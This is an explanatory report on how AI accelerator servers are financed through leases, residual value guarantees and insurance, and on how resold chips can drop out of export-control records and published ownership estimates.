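# Residual Value Guarantees in GPU Leasing and the Tracking of Resold AI Chips

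## How AI chips are leased and how they are tracked

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Nvidia sells most of the world's supply, and people still call the chips GPUs because Nvidia's designs grew out of graphics cards. Harrsen (2026), in *How to finance AI infrastructure*, puts the price of a server built around Nvidia's H100, the standard chip of 2023 and 2024, at $200,000 to $450,000, and one built around the newer B200 at more than $500,000. Many companies that want these servers can't or would rather not pay for them outright, so someone else buys the servers and leases them out. If the rent covers only part of the price, the buyer is betting that the server's value at the end of the lease, called its residual value, will cover the rest.

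In August 2026, NVIDIA announced partnerships with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR to set up financing platforms, with a target of raising more than $500 billion over time. The company wrote that in some cases it "may provide" support for residual value, covering up to 25% of a project. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Keep the “Infra” in AI Infra* (2026) points out that the agreements were still memoranda of understanding. Even so, a large amount of money now depends on the resale price of used AI chips and on whether there are buyers for them.

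Governments and researchers care about the same machines for another reason: they want to know who has them.

### One server, from the factory to its second owner

Suppose a server with eight H100s costs $400,000. Nvidia sells the chips to a server maker such as Dell or Supermicro, which assembles the machine. A financing company buys the server and leases it for three years to a neocloud, one of the newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. When the lease ends, the neocloud returns the server and the financing company sells it.

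| Stage | Who holds title | Who has the machine | Who loses if its value falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the sale | Server maker | Server maker | Server maker |
| During the lease | Financing company | Neocloud | Financing company |
| After the return | Financing company | Financing company or its agent | Financing company, less anything a guarantor pays |
| After the second sale | New buyer | New buyer | New buyer |

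The financing company is often little more than a legal shell. Pinsent Masons' *AI chip financing* describes the arrangement behind Nvidia's platforms, in which investors fund a vehicle that buys the chips and keeps title to them, and the user's rent pays off the vehicle's debt. The debt is layered, with junior investors earning more than senior investors but taking losses first. If the server turns out to be worth less than planned, the loss passes up through these layers and may reach a pension fund.

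The neocloud carries a different risk, since it owes the same rent whatever it can charge its own customers. According to NVIDIA, the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from about $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to about $2.35 in March 2026. For the eight-GPU server, rented out around the clock, that would raise yearly revenue from roughly $119,000 to $165,000. The neocloud keeps the gain from a rise like that, but it would also bear the loss from a fall of the same size. If the loss were bad enough that the neocloud stopped paying rent, the financing company would get its server back early and in a poor market.

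Suppose instead that all goes well until the lease ends. The financing company has counted on selling the used server for $100,000, but the best offer is $60,000. It loses $40,000 unless someone promised at the outset to cover some or all of the gap, which is called a residual value guarantee. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, a law firm, argues that the test of residual value is whether a customer will still pay for the capacity after the first term, since a machine can work well and still have no customers.

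There is some reason to expect demand for servers returned after a lease. Nvidia reports that customers still use its A100 commercially, six years after its introduction in 2020, and still sign multi-year contracts for it. Nvidia has an obvious interest in saying so, but if the report is even roughly right, someone else can use a server returned after three years for a good part of its working life.

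### Operating leases, finance leases and loans

In an operating lease, the lessee pays to use the equipment for part of its life and then returns it, so the lessor (the owner) bears the fall in value. Leasing companies often sell this as a "fair market value" lease; Harrsen, an executive at the lessor CHG-Meridian, recommends terms of two to three years. In a finance lease, the lessee pays for nearly the whole machine and bears the fall in value itself. The simplest form is the dollar-buyout lease, in which the lessee keeps the equipment at the end for a nominal sum. A loan secured on chips involves no lessor. The neocloud owns the servers from the first day, and the lender may seize and sell them if the neocloud defaults.

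Real contracts do not always fit these categories. The cloud company IREN (2025) raised $102 million through a 36-month lease covering 100% of the price of GPUs it had already bought. The payments were calculated from an interest rate, which makes the lease close to a loan in substance. IREN borrowed outright for a later purchase, through a $1.2 billion secured loan and $1.2 billion in secured notes, as Pulse 2.0's *Blue Owl Leads $2.4 Billion IREN AI Factory Financing* describes. QumulusAI, a smaller neocloud, leased 50 B200 servers for fixed payments of about $26 million over three years, or $520,000 a server, with an option to buy them at the end. If the servers cost about what Harrsen quotes, the payments alone roughly equal the purchase price, so even after allowing for interest, the lessor depends little on the servers' resale value.

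Companies often prefer an operating lease because it keeps debt off their books, and a residual value guarantee can help them get one. Clifford Chance's *GPU infrastructure* (2026) gives the example of a $27 billion data-centre financing by Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl in Louisiana. The parties secured operating-lease treatment with a four-year lease, four-year renewal terms and a guaranteed residual value. The asset was a data centre, but the same technique applies to chip leases.

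The label matters for tracking chips because it determines who will sell them. After an operating lease, the seller is a financing company that has no use for the GPUs itself. After a finance lease or a loan, it is the neocloud, which may well keep running them.

### Three kinds of tracking

A lease separates a chip's owner from its user, which complicates tracking it. According to Pinsent Masons, when the lessor keeps title, it may be unclear which party is responsible for complying with export law, or how that law treats a chip that goes to a new lessee when the first lease ends.

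Since November 2023, US export controls have required a licence to send advanced chips to a company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in China, Macau or certain other countries. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* stresses that this holds even if the company takes delivery somewhere else. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the US Commerce Department office that grants the licences, cites national security and foreign policy as the reasons for the controls in its January 2026 rule on how it reviews applications.

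Reporting rules determine who must tell a government about computing capacity. They are based on the idea that training the most capable AI models takes very large clusters of chips, so a government that knows who has these clusters knows who could be training such models. The rules are meant for large installations, and a single eight-GPU server would not trigger them.

Published counts of who owns AI chips are researchers' estimates, because chip companies do not consistently disclose how much they sell or to whom. The most detailed come from the research group Epoch AI, which wants to show which companies control the world's AI computing power. Epoch keeps separate tallies of chips sold and chips owned. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes a third tally, added in September 2026, of how much capacity the leading developers use. To add up different chips, Epoch converts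 them into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI bases its estimates of who owns Nvidia's chips mainly on first sales. It takes Nvidia's revenue, which Nvidia records when it delivers to its immediate customer (often a server maker), and divides it among the big buyers using company statements, analysts' estimates and capital spending. For a few owners, such as the neocloud CoreWeave, it uses the capacity of their data centres. Epoch estimates that Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together own around 60% of all Nvidia computing capacity, and that roughly a quarter belongs to a mixed group of others, including dozens of neoclouds, for which it knows of no full breakdown.

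Epoch says it assigns ownership "informally". It tracks control rather than legal title, so chips that belong to a financing vehicle may appear under the company that runs them. For example, investors own part of the AI developer xAI's Colossus 2 data centre, but Epoch lists all of it under xAI for simplicity. InforCapital's *Apollo backs $3.5B GPU lease to power xAI compute* describes a $3.5 billion deal through which xAI also leases chips. Epoch's choice is sensible for judging who can train a large model, but its count may omit the lessor, the party most likely to sell the chips later.

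### Four ways out of the tracked supply

In this report, the "tracked supply" means the chips whose current owner and location anyone can learn from government records, manufacturers' records or published estimates. It is smaller than the number of chips sold. The neocloud in the example would probably be grouped with the unnamed owners in Epoch's ownership tally from the start, and as of early 2026 that tally did not cover location. Chips that start in the tracked supply can leave it in four ways.

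Diversion means moving chips to a buyer, use or country that export controls forbid. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors accused several Supermicro employees of shipping at least $500 million worth of Nvidia servers to China, and possibly as much as $2.5 billion. Epoch estimates that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached mainland China in breach of the controls during 2024 and 2025. Its median estimate of what Chinese customers have bought from Nvidia through official channels since 2022 is 400,000. The estimate of diverted chips is a rough national total and does not identify individual owners.

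A chip can also leave through an unrecorded transfer, which is a lawful sale to an owner not named in any tracking record. The financing company in the example might sell its returned server to a small cloud firm in Poland that nobody counts. Sellers also offer larger lots. *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reported that sellers began offering thousands of Nvidia's B300s in November 2026, after the US restricted Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips. A buyer in a permitted country could legally buy them without appearing in any published count. The example is imperfect because the sellers had meant these B300s for data centres that rent computing power to Chinese firms, and some may never have been unboxed, which would make them surplus new stock rather than second-hand chips.

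A resold chip can also stay counted under its old owner, because Epoch's published method has no step for later resale. Suppose that in 2027 Microsoft sells 10,000 of the H100s it bought in 2023. Epoch worked out Microsoft's holdings from the company's share of Nvidia's sales, so the 10,000 would still be counted as Microsoft's. The sale may also be an unrecorded transfer, because the buyer's name is missing and the seller is still listed as the owner.

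Finally, researchers may count a chip as retired while it is still running. CoreWeave ended 2022 with 17,000 GPUs, mostly older or lower-powered models. Epoch leaves them out of its estimate, partly because it does not know the mix and partly because many "have likely been retired". For its 2023 figures, it assumes that about half were gone by the end of that year. Any that CoreWeave sold and that still run elsewhere are missing from the ownership tally. These numbers are small next to the roughly 520,000 GPUs that Epoch thinks CoreWeave held at the end of 2025, but they will not stay small if the far larger purchases of 2023 and 2024 are eventually treated the same way. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* has the opposite fault, because it does not deduct retired chips and so still counts those scrapped years ago.

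Diversion is the only one of the four that is necessarily unlawful. A lessor that sells a used server to a university in Germany has done nothing wrong, and neither has a researcher whose estimate is a year out of date. But a lawful sale can come before an unlawful one, and the unlawful sale is harder to spot when fewer people know where the chip went after the lawful one.

### The argument in four steps

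Put leasing and tracking together and a worry follows. It runs like this:

1. Guarantees bring more used chips to sale. If someone else covers part of the residual value, financing companies will buy more chips and lease them out on terms that bring the chips back, and whoever gets them back has to find a new user.
2. Resale passes those chips to owners whom no record names.
3. Export controls, reporting rules and published chip counts do not extend to the new owners.
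4. So the chips leave the tracked supply.

The conclusion depends on the three claims before it, and each could be wrong. A neocloud that buys its chips outright will also eventually sell them, so a guarantee may change who sells the chips, or when, without adding any to the market. The buyers of used chips may turn out to be large, well-known cloud companies. An export licence may carry conditions that still bind a second owner. A chip also can't leave the tracked supply unless it was tracked to begin with, and that is already doubtful for many of the neoclouds most likely to lease their chips.

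## Residual value: what a used AI chip is expected to be worth

The financing company in the earlier example had to choose its $100,000 figure three years before anyone could check it. A residual value is a forecast the lessor makes when the lease begins, and people easily confuse it with other figures for the same machine.

Book value is the price the owner paid minus the depreciation charged so far, so it depends on accounting policy. According to Data Gravity's *How the GPU Became Collateral* (2026), the neocloud CoreWeave depreciates its GPUs over six years, while its rival Nebius uses four. If each charges the same amount every year until the value reaches zero, a $300,000 server has a book value of $150,000 at CoreWeave after three years and $75,000 at Nebius.

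Fair market value is the price an informed buyer and an informed seller would agree on when neither is forced to trade. Forced-sale value is what an owner gets when it must sell quickly, as a lender often must after a default. A server's value depends heavily on whether the buyer takes it over while it is running or has to move it. Data Gravity puts hardware that is two or three years old at 50–70% of its price when new if a buyer takes over the working cluster. If the seller has to uninstall, recertify and break up the cluster in a distressed sale, the range is 30–50%, not counting the cost of fitting the racks into a different building.

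| Value | What it measures | A $300,000 server after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Residual value | The lessor's forecast at the start of the lease | Whatever the lessor assumed |
| Book value | Price less depreciation so far | $150,000 (six-year life) or $75,000 (four-year life) |
| Fair market value, running in place | An unhurried sale to a buyer who takes over the cluster | $150,000–$210,000 |
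| Forced-sale value | A quick sale of uninstalled equipment | $90,000–$150,000 |

A lessor would like to receive the third figure. But a server that a lessee returns has already been removed from the building where it was installed, so the lessor may receive an amount closer to the figure in the last row, even without a default.

### How the residual sets the rent

Take a server that costs $300,000, the middle of the range of $100,000 to $500,000 that the valuation firm Kroll's *Valuing AI Servers* gives for earlier generations of GPU server. The lessor leases it out for 36 months, with payments at the end of each month, and wants to earn 0.75% a month on its money. If C is the cost, R the residual value, i the monthly rate and n the number of months, the payment is:

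payment = [C − R ÷ (1 + i)^n] × i ÷ [1 − (1 + i)^−n]

The first bracket is the part of the price that the rent has to recover. The lessor expects a residual of $90,000 in three years, which is worth $68,773 today at 0.75% a month, so the rent must cover the remaining $231,227 of the price. The rest of the formula spreads that sum over 36 equal payments with interest, which comes to about $7,353 a month.

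| Residual assumed | Monthly payment | Total rent | Total received if the server then sells for $30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $90,000 | $7,353 | $264,700 | $294,700 |
| $30,000 | $8,811 | $317,200 | $347,200 |
| None | $9,540 | $343,400 | $373,400 |

Every $10,000 added to the assumed residual lowers the monthly payment by about $243. A lessor that assumes a residual of $90,000 but gets only $30,000 collects a total of $294,700 over three years on a server that cost it $300,000. It loses $5,300, before any interest on money it borrowed.

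The lessor probably did borrow. *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026) puts typical loans at 70–80% of the value of the GPUs. At 80%, the lessor's own stake in the server is $60,000, equal to the error in its forecast.

Competition makes the problem worse because business tends to go to the lessor with the most optimistic forecast of residual value. A customer quoted $7,353 and $8,811 for the same server will take the cheaper one. A guarantee, such as the support of up to 25% that Nvidia has floated, would let a lessor quote the lower rent without bearing all the risk that the forecast is too high.

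### How aircraft and car lessors do it

Aircraft lessors have faced the same problem for decades, and their appraisers distinguish between two values. An aircraft's base value is what it should fetch in a stable market, with supply and demand in reasonable balance. Its market value is what it would probably fetch today, which falls below base value in a slump and rises above it in a shortage. A lessor can't know what the market will be like when a lease ends in ten years, so it starts with a forecast of base value and adjusts for the condition of the engines and airframe. Data Gravity says aircraft leasing works because there is half a century of residual-value data on an asset that lasts about 25 years.

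Car lessors base residual values on a large number of used-car sales. Manheim, the auction business whose prices US lenders use as a benchmark, handles more than five million transactions a year. A lessor can look up recent prices for three-year-old cars of the same model and mileage and set the residual as a percentage of the new price. The forecast can still be wrong, but the owner finds out quickly. Zeoli (2026) writes in *How Long Does a GPU Last?* that rental-car companies revise their depreciation every quarter based on used-car prices, and Hertz took a $245 million charge in late 2023 when the resale values of its electric cars fell.

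The electric-car episode is the closest of these to the chip market, because much of the trouble came from the manufacturer. *AI Chip Lifespans*, a note from Princeton CITP's technology policy clinic, reports that when Tesla cut its new-car prices, used Teslas lost 25–30% of their value a year. Nvidia can have the same effect without cutting prices, because a new chip that does more work per dollar lowers what buyers will pay for the old one.

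### What chip lessors have to go on

Lessors of AI chips have little resale history to draw on. The H100 dates from 2022, and a company that leased one out for three years in 2023 has only recently got it back. Earlier data-centre GPUs have longer resale histories, but they sold into a far smaller market.

There is also little public data on sales. The broadest dataset, compiled by CCIR and cited by Data Gravity, covers three years and contains 10,911 units sold for $26.3 million. The average is about $2,400 a unit, far below what dealers quote for a used A100 or H100, so most of the units must have been older or cheaper models. The dataset excludes private sales between companies. Some of the biggest owners also cannot add to the public record of sales. *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that the loan agreements of CoreWeave, IREN and the neocloud Nscale bar them from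 selling GPU servers in the ordinary course of business.

A lessor also can't look up the future price in a financial market. In July 2026, Nishball and colleagues found no active derivatives market that could serve as a reference for residual value, and noted that companies negotiate GPU rentals privately. CME, an exchange, planned to list futures on H100 and B200 rents that October. Even an active futures market would cover only hourly rental prices, and the owner would still have to guess the machine's condition, location and moving costs.

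Finally, new chip generations do not arrive at a steady interval. Introl's *Secondary GPU Markets* puts two years between designs, with the A100 in 2020, the H100 in 2022 and the B200 in 2024. Princeton CITP puts the current interval at 12 to 18 months. During a 36-month server lease, one or two new generations would come out at the two-year interval, and two or three at the shorter one.

### What the chips rent for

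Rents are much easier to find than sale prices, so most of the argument about residual value is based on rents. The H100 figures below come from Zeoli, NVIDIA and EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

| Date | Kind of price | Dollars per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | Market rate | More than 8.00 |
| Mid-2024 | Spot | 4.77 |
| Early 2025 | Spot | 3.60 |
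| October 2025 | One-year contract | 1.70 |
| October 2025 | On demand, median | About 2.00 |
| March 2026 | One-year contract | 2.35 |
| June 2026 | On demand, median | 2.70 |
| 14 September 2026 | Spot | 2.75 |
| Mid-October 2026 | Index of transactions | 2.74 |
| Mid-October 2026 | Advertised, median | 3.53 |

The kinds of price are not interchangeable. In October 2026, sellers were asking nearly 30% more than customers in the index were paying. Within each kind, rents fell steeply until October 2025 and then rose by more than a third over the following months. By July 2026, some neoclouds were asking customers on one-year contracts to pay the full amount up front, according to Nishball and colleagues.

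There are signs that the market has turned again. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, wrote at the end of November that SpaceX had cut its rents for Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, from $15.50 to about $11 an hour. Both rents are well above the $5.30 to $7.05 that NVIDIA quoted for the B200 in August, so the 29% cut is more informative than the rents themselves. Parekh also expects the new US limits on Chinese companies' remote access to chips to free up more capacity.

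A three-year lease that began in late 2023 would have run through the collapse in prices and most of the recovery. If the lease had ended a year earlier, the lessor would have got the server back when prices were lowest.

### From rent to resale price

A used chip's resale price is what a buyer will pay for all the hours it has left, after accounting for the cost of running it. The resale price moves with the hourly rent, but it should swing more widely because the running cost doesn't fall when the rent does.

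Zeoli's figures can be used to estimate how much more. They assume an H100 that cost $40,000, including its share of the server and network, is rented out for 6,132 hours a year (70% of the time), and costs about $0.40 an hour in power and space. Suppose the chip is three years old, has three years left, and its rent falls by 18% a year, Zeoli's estimate for the A100. Starting from the October 2025 contract rent of $1.70 an hour, it would earn about $18,600 over those three years, after power and space. Starting from the March 2026 rent of $2.35, which is 38% higher, it would earn about $28,600, an increase of more than half. Two lessors who set residuals in those two months could both have calculated correctly and still differed by about $10,000 per chip.

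A buyer would pay less than either amount, since it has to wait for the money, bear the risk and install the machine. Available asking prices are roughly in line with this. IntuitionLabs, quoting the marketplace Compute Exchange, gives $15,000 to $28,000 for a used H100, or 60–70% of the new price. Hashrate Index, a company blog, gives about $7,800 to $18,900 for a used A100, depending on version and condition, and reports that used H100s were priced at $50,000 when they were scarcest. IntuitionLabs also links to a Reddit thread that puts the smaller A100 at $2,000 to $4,000 on eBay, well under the dealer price. These figures are quotes and anecdotes, and nobody publishes how many chips sell at such prices.

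The Financial Times reported a more pessimistic forecast in September 2026. 凤凰网's *AI豪赌升温，华尔街围着GPU玩起金融工程* (2026), a Chinese summary of the article, attributes it only to "a research institution". The institution estimated that a system of eight H100s was still worth about $320,000, close to its original price. If the supply of computing power caught up with demand, the system could be worth about two-thirds of that a year later and about $30,000 after six years.

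Both forecasts imply the same rate of decline, since a machine that loses a third of its value every year goes from $320,000 to about $28,000 in six years. At that rate, the $300,000 server in the lease calculation would be worth about $89,000 after 36 months, so a lessor who assumed $90,000 would be nearly right. The server would have to lose more than half its value each year to be worth $30,000 by then.

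In the aircraft appraisers' terms, $320,000 is a market value in a shortage. The forecast describes what happens when the shortage ends, which is closer to what a lessor needs to know. The $320,000 starting figure is itself uncertain, since eight used H100s would cost between $120,000 and $224,000 at IntuitionLabs' prices. The processors, memory and networking around them explain some of the gap, but probably not $100,000 or more.

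### Wear and obsolescence

A chip can lose value because it breaks down or because a better chip is released. So far, nearly all of the loss seems to come from better chips.

Those who think chips wear out quickly often cite Meta's account of training Llama 3, in which 16,384 H100s suffered 419 unplanned stoppages in 54 days. McNulty (2026), in *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth*, derives a failure rate of about 9% a year from this. Zeoli objects that Meta was counting interrupted jobs, and that a restart clears most memory errors. Zeoli instead uses replacement data from Delta, a US research cluster. Its operators replaced six cards in total among 448 A100s over 895 days and 608 H100s over 146 days, which is a yearly rate of 0.36% for the A100 and 0.82% for the H100.

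Zeoli is right about what Meta counted, but the H100 rate is weak evidence because it implies that the operators replaced only two H100s, over a period of less than five months. The A100 figure covers a longer period, and a third record supports the same conclusion. The Oak Ridge laboratory ran 27,756 older V100s for five and a half years at more than 80% utilisation, and only 0.4% of them ever had a serious memory error. Cloud companies have also kept old GPUs running. Google shut down its last P100s in September 2026, nine years after the chip's launch, and Microsoft retired the V100 after eight.

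McNulty's better argument is that a cluster's worth depends on how well its operators have set it up and maintained it, and on whether the people who know its quirks still work there. A lender who seizes a cluster gets the hardware without the staff. A lessor has a similar problem because, even if hardly any chips fail, a buyer can't tell from the outside how well someone has maintained a particular server.

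### Nvidia, Burry and the Princeton note

Nvidia argues that its chips can keep earning revenue for close to a decade. It cites the A100's six years in use, the rise in H100 rents, and its continuing improvements to CUDA, its programming software, which let installed chips do more work. It also says that almost any cloud company can use its chips, which widens the pool of future customers.

The A100 supports the claim that old chips stay useful. Amazon first rented it out at $4.10 an hour in 2020, and by September 2026 it rented for $1.02 to $1.58, according to Zeoli. That is still about three times the cost of power and space. In August CoreWeave signed a contract for A100s that runs into 2029. But the chip's rent has fallen 60–75%, which matters to a lessor as much as how long the chip stays in service. Amazon's list prices tend to be high, so the true fall may be somewhat smaller. CUDA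 protects the value of old chips less than Nvidia suggests, because better software also speeds up the newer chips that compete with them.

The rise in rents is weaker evidence still. Nvidia measures it from October 2025, when one-year rents were at their lowest, and a rise during a shortage is a poor guide to what happens after the shortage ends. In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, took the opposite view, saying that nobody would take Hoppers (the H100's generation) even as a gift once Blackwell shipped in volume, according to 金融界's *英伟达(NVDA.US)5000亿美元AI融资局复盘* (2026), a Chinese account of the company's financing plan. Blackwell has since shipped, and H100 rents have risen. Even if Huang was half joking, his error about the next year suggests that lessors should be modest about predicting the next three.

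Michael Burry, the investor who bet against US mortgages before the 2008 crisis, thinks owners are depreciating their chips too slowly. According to 金融界, he estimates that the largest cloud companies will understate their depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, because owners who upgrade their chips every two or three years should not depreciate them over five to seven. Cloud companies have lengthened their depreciation schedules. The analyst firm theCUBE Research traces the change to January 2020, when Amazon went from three years to four, and the three largest providers later settled on six. Schedules have since diverged, and Amazon shortened the lives of some of its servers in the same quarter of 2025 that Meta lengthened its own.

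If Burry means that chips are useless after three years, the A100 is a counterexample. A company that upgrades every two years can use its old chips for less demanding work or sell them to a buyer with lower requirements. His argument is stronger as a claim about value. In Zeoli's example, a $40,000 H100 earns about $32,500 after running costs in its first year, $17,800 in its second and $14,700 in its third, then perhaps $12,000 in each of the next three if rents hold. Depreciating the chip evenly over six years charges $6,667 a year and leaves a book value of $20,000 after three. Charging more in the early years, when the chip earns more, would leave about $11,400. Even if Burry is wrong about how long chips last, he can be right that their owners' books overstate the chips' value midway through their lives, at about three years old, when many leases end.

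Nvidia's defenders describe a cascade in which chips move from training the largest models to running finished ones, and then to general scientific computing. Princeton CITP argues that for this cascade to support resale prices, there must be enough buyers for the old chips, new chips must not arrive faster than those buyers can absorb the old ones, and rents should already show healthy demand.

Rents have contradicted the note's view. In December 2025, when an H100 rented for $2.10 an hour and an A100 for $1.35, the note concluded that both rents had fallen to running costs plus a small margin. It predicted that Blackwell would make H100s uneconomic wherever power was short. But on Zeoli's costs, $1.35 was more than three times the cost of an A100's power and space. That comparison leaves out staff, repairs and idle hours, so the real margin was thinner. H100 rents also rose afterwards,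 even as Blackwell spread.

Power shortages also seem to give owners reasons both to replace old chips and to keep them. An owner with a fixed supply of electricity can get more computing from it by replacing an H100 with a newer, more efficient chip. But Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* gives power constraints and legacy infrastructure as the reasons old GPUs remain profitable. An old chip in an old building already has electricity and cooling, and its owner may be unable to get new chips or fit them in. This helps the chip's current operator, but not a lessor with an uninstalled server, who has to find a buyer with spare power.

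The note's first two conditions therefore still matter, and nobody has really tested them, since 2026 prices come from a market with few sellers. According to the note, a buyer of used H100s needs power, cooling, networking and expertise, and the companies with all of these are largely the ones that will be selling. The supply of used equipment is also about to grow. The four largest buyers of AI equipment spent roughly $230 billion on capital projects in 2024 and $380 billion in 2025, and planned about $670 billion for 2026. If chips keep roughly the same share of that spending, nearly three times as much equipment will turn three years old in 2029 as in 2027.

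Lenders have mostly avoided taking a side. Gulf Times' *Nvidia's bet that its chips can finance the AI boom* (2026) reports that bankers told Reuters the market was not ready to treat Nvidia's chips as an asset like aircraft, and that some wanted stronger guarantees than Nvidia had first outlined. Lenders look instead at who has promised to pay the rent. CoreWeave pays 2.25 percentage points over the benchmark rate when its customer is one of the largest cloud companies, and 4.5 to 5.5 points when its customers are weaker, on broadly the same hardware. The loans are meant to be paid off before the resale price matters, and when Data Gravity searched one of CoreWeave's newest loan agreements, it found no mention of "appraisal", "residual value" or "remarketing".

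A lessor under an operating lease can't do that, because it recovers part of its money only when it sells or re-leases the server. The current lessee is often its best customer. Cape Fear Advisors observe that installed racks rarely move, so when a contract ends, the hours they produce are usually repriced and the hardware stays in place. On Data Gravity's ranges, a $300,000 server might be worth $150,000 or more to someone who keeps it running, but as little as $90,000 to a buyer who has to move it. A lessor that can choose will therefore try to renew the lease or sell to the lessee before looking for another customer.

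## Guarantees and insurance: who pays, and who ends up with the chips

When a lessee neither renews the lease nor buys the server, the lessor has to sell or re-lease the uninstalled server at the market price. A guarantee or an insurance policy can shift part of the risk of a low price to someone else. Several different kinds of contract do this, and who ends up with the chips depends on the contract.

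Suppose a lessor buys a server for $300,000, leases it out for three years and counts on selling it for $90,000 afterward. When the lease ends, the best offer is $60,000.

### Who covers the missing $30,000

Under a lessee's guarantee, the company that used the server pays the lessor $30,000, and the lessor sells the server for $60,000. If the lease also lets the lessee buy the server for $90,000, keeping it costs only $60,000 more than returning it. A running server is usually worth more than an uninstalled one, so a lessee that still has work for the machine tends to keep it.

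Shortfall cover works the same way, except that an outsider such as the manufacturer or an insurer pays the $30,000 and never takes possession of the server. The lessor ends up with $90,000 whether the server sells for $60,000 or $80,000, so it has little reason to hold out for a better price. Insurers that cover the residual value of other equipment usually guard against this by having the machine appraised and paying less if the appraisal is above the sale price. AI chips are harder to appraise because there are few recorded sales to compare.

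Under a takeover guarantee, the guarantor pays the full $90,000 and receives the server. It loses $30,000 if it can resell the server for only $60,000, but gains $60,000, before costs, if the server is worth $150,000. This is closer to a sale agreed three years in advance than to insurance, because the guarantor always gets the server, even when the lessor could have sold it for more.

Index-settled cover pays according to a published index. Suppose a policy pays the amount by which an index of used-server prices falls below $90,000, and the index stands at $70,000. The lessor receives $20,000 whether it sells the server for $60,000, sells it for $85,000 or leases it out again. According to LexisNexis' *Insuring for Climate Change: The Role of Parametric Insurance*, the holder's actual losses are "nearly irrelevant" under such a policy. A lessor that sells for $60,000 ends up with $80,000,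 $10,000 short of the $90,000 level. Insurers call this mismatch between payout and loss basis risk. In exchange, the lessor can collect without selling the server.

Finally, some policies protect lenders, paying only if a borrower defaults and the seized chips sell for too little. They pay nothing if the lease runs to its end, however little the server is then worth.

| Form | When it pays | Payment in the example | Who has the server afterwards |
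|---|---|---|---|
| Lessee's guarantee | The server sells for less than the lessee promised | $30,000 | The buyer, or the lessee if it keeps the server |
| Shortfall cover | The server sells for less than an outsider promised | $30,000 | The buyer |
| Takeover guarantee | The lease ends | $90,000 | The guarantor, then its customer |
| Index-settled cover | The index falls below an agreed level | $20,000, with the index at $70,000 | Anyone the lessor chooses, or the lessor itself |
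| Cover for a lender | The borrower defaults and the seized server sells for too little | Nothing, as nobody has defaulted | After a default, the buyer at the lender's sale |
| Guarantee of rent or debt | The tenant or borrower stops paying | Nothing | Unaffected by the guarantee |

The last row, a guarantee of rent or debt, is easy to mistake for the others, but it covers a company's promise to pay, whatever its equipment is worth. If a neocloud pays its rent for three years and then returns a worthless server, the guarantor owes nothing.

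### The Ohio guarantee

The largest promise that news reports have described as a residual value guarantee does not cover chips. Nvidia's Form 10-Q (a quarterly report to the US securities regulator) for the three months to 26 July disclosed guarantees with a maximum cost of $108.5 billion (Nvidia, 2026). Of this, $3.5 billion covers rent that certain AI cloud companies owe on their data centres. The other $105 billion, which Nvidia signed for in August, supports a campus in Pike County, Ohio, where OpenAI will lease about 4.25 gigawatts of capacity from the developer SB Energy for 20 years.

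The Ohio guarantee covers land, power and "shell", the industry's term for a data-centre building without the computers. It could outlast several sets of chips. If OpenAI replaced them every six years, it would be on its fourth set by the end of the lease. In return, the campus will host only Nvidia's AI equipment, with limited exceptions, so Nvidia is supporting the buildings in order to sell chips.

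Dina (2026), in *Nvidia is not backing OpenAI’s rent. It is backing the buildings*, compares the arrangement to a car lease. If OpenAI defaults or becomes insolvent, SB Energy must try to relet the site at the same price, then try to sell it. Nvidia pays only the remaining shortfall. OpenAI has agreed to repay Nvidia, but that promise may be worth little if OpenAI is insolvent.

Nvidia itself describes something closer to a rent guarantee. It says the guarantee covers only defined portions of OpenAI's lease and power payments, and that its exposure falls as OpenAI pays. The guarantee also ends if OpenAI achieves a satisfactory credit rating, which would make little sense if it guaranteed the building's value. Both accounts could be right if the missed payments cap the claim and any proceeds from reletting or selling the building reduce it. Either way, the claim doesn't depend on the price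 of used chips.

Most of the exposure has also yet to begin. The guarantee takes effect in nine phases as the leases begin, and Nvidia expects the first phase in its fiscal year 2029, which starts in January 2028. International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026) reports that the maximum for all of Nvidia's guarantees had risen by $9.5 billion by November. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026), Nvidia had not yet paid anything.

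Nvidia also supports its customers' income by committing to rent capacity on the systems it sells to AI cloud companies, under agreements that typically last six years. A cloud company can stop serving Nvidia whenever another customer will pay more. Nvidia put these commitments at $36 billion at the end of July. The commitments support installed chips more than returned ones, because a cloud company with an assured customer has good reason to keep its chips in place for six years.

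### Two readings of Nvidia's 25%

Under the $500 billion financing plan of August 2026, Nvidia has offered to support the value of the chips themselves. Nvidia describes the figure as the total that the six firms' platforms are meant to raise over time, not as a single fund or a commitment to any one customer.

Apollo (2026) noted that the agreements were not yet final in August. International Business Times reported that the $118 billion of guarantees Nvidia later disclosed would require payment only if a partner defaults. Residual value support would also require payment when a lease ends normally but the chips sell badly. This suggests that Nvidia had not signed any such support on a large scale by 25 October, though it could have done so since.

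Accounts of what Nvidia has offered also differ. Nvidia wrote that it may support residual value "for up to 25% of an opportunity", deciding project by project, which limits how much it pays. Pinsent Masons instead describes a commitment that the chips will keep at least 25% of their original value throughout the lease, so Nvidia would start to pay if their value fell below that level.

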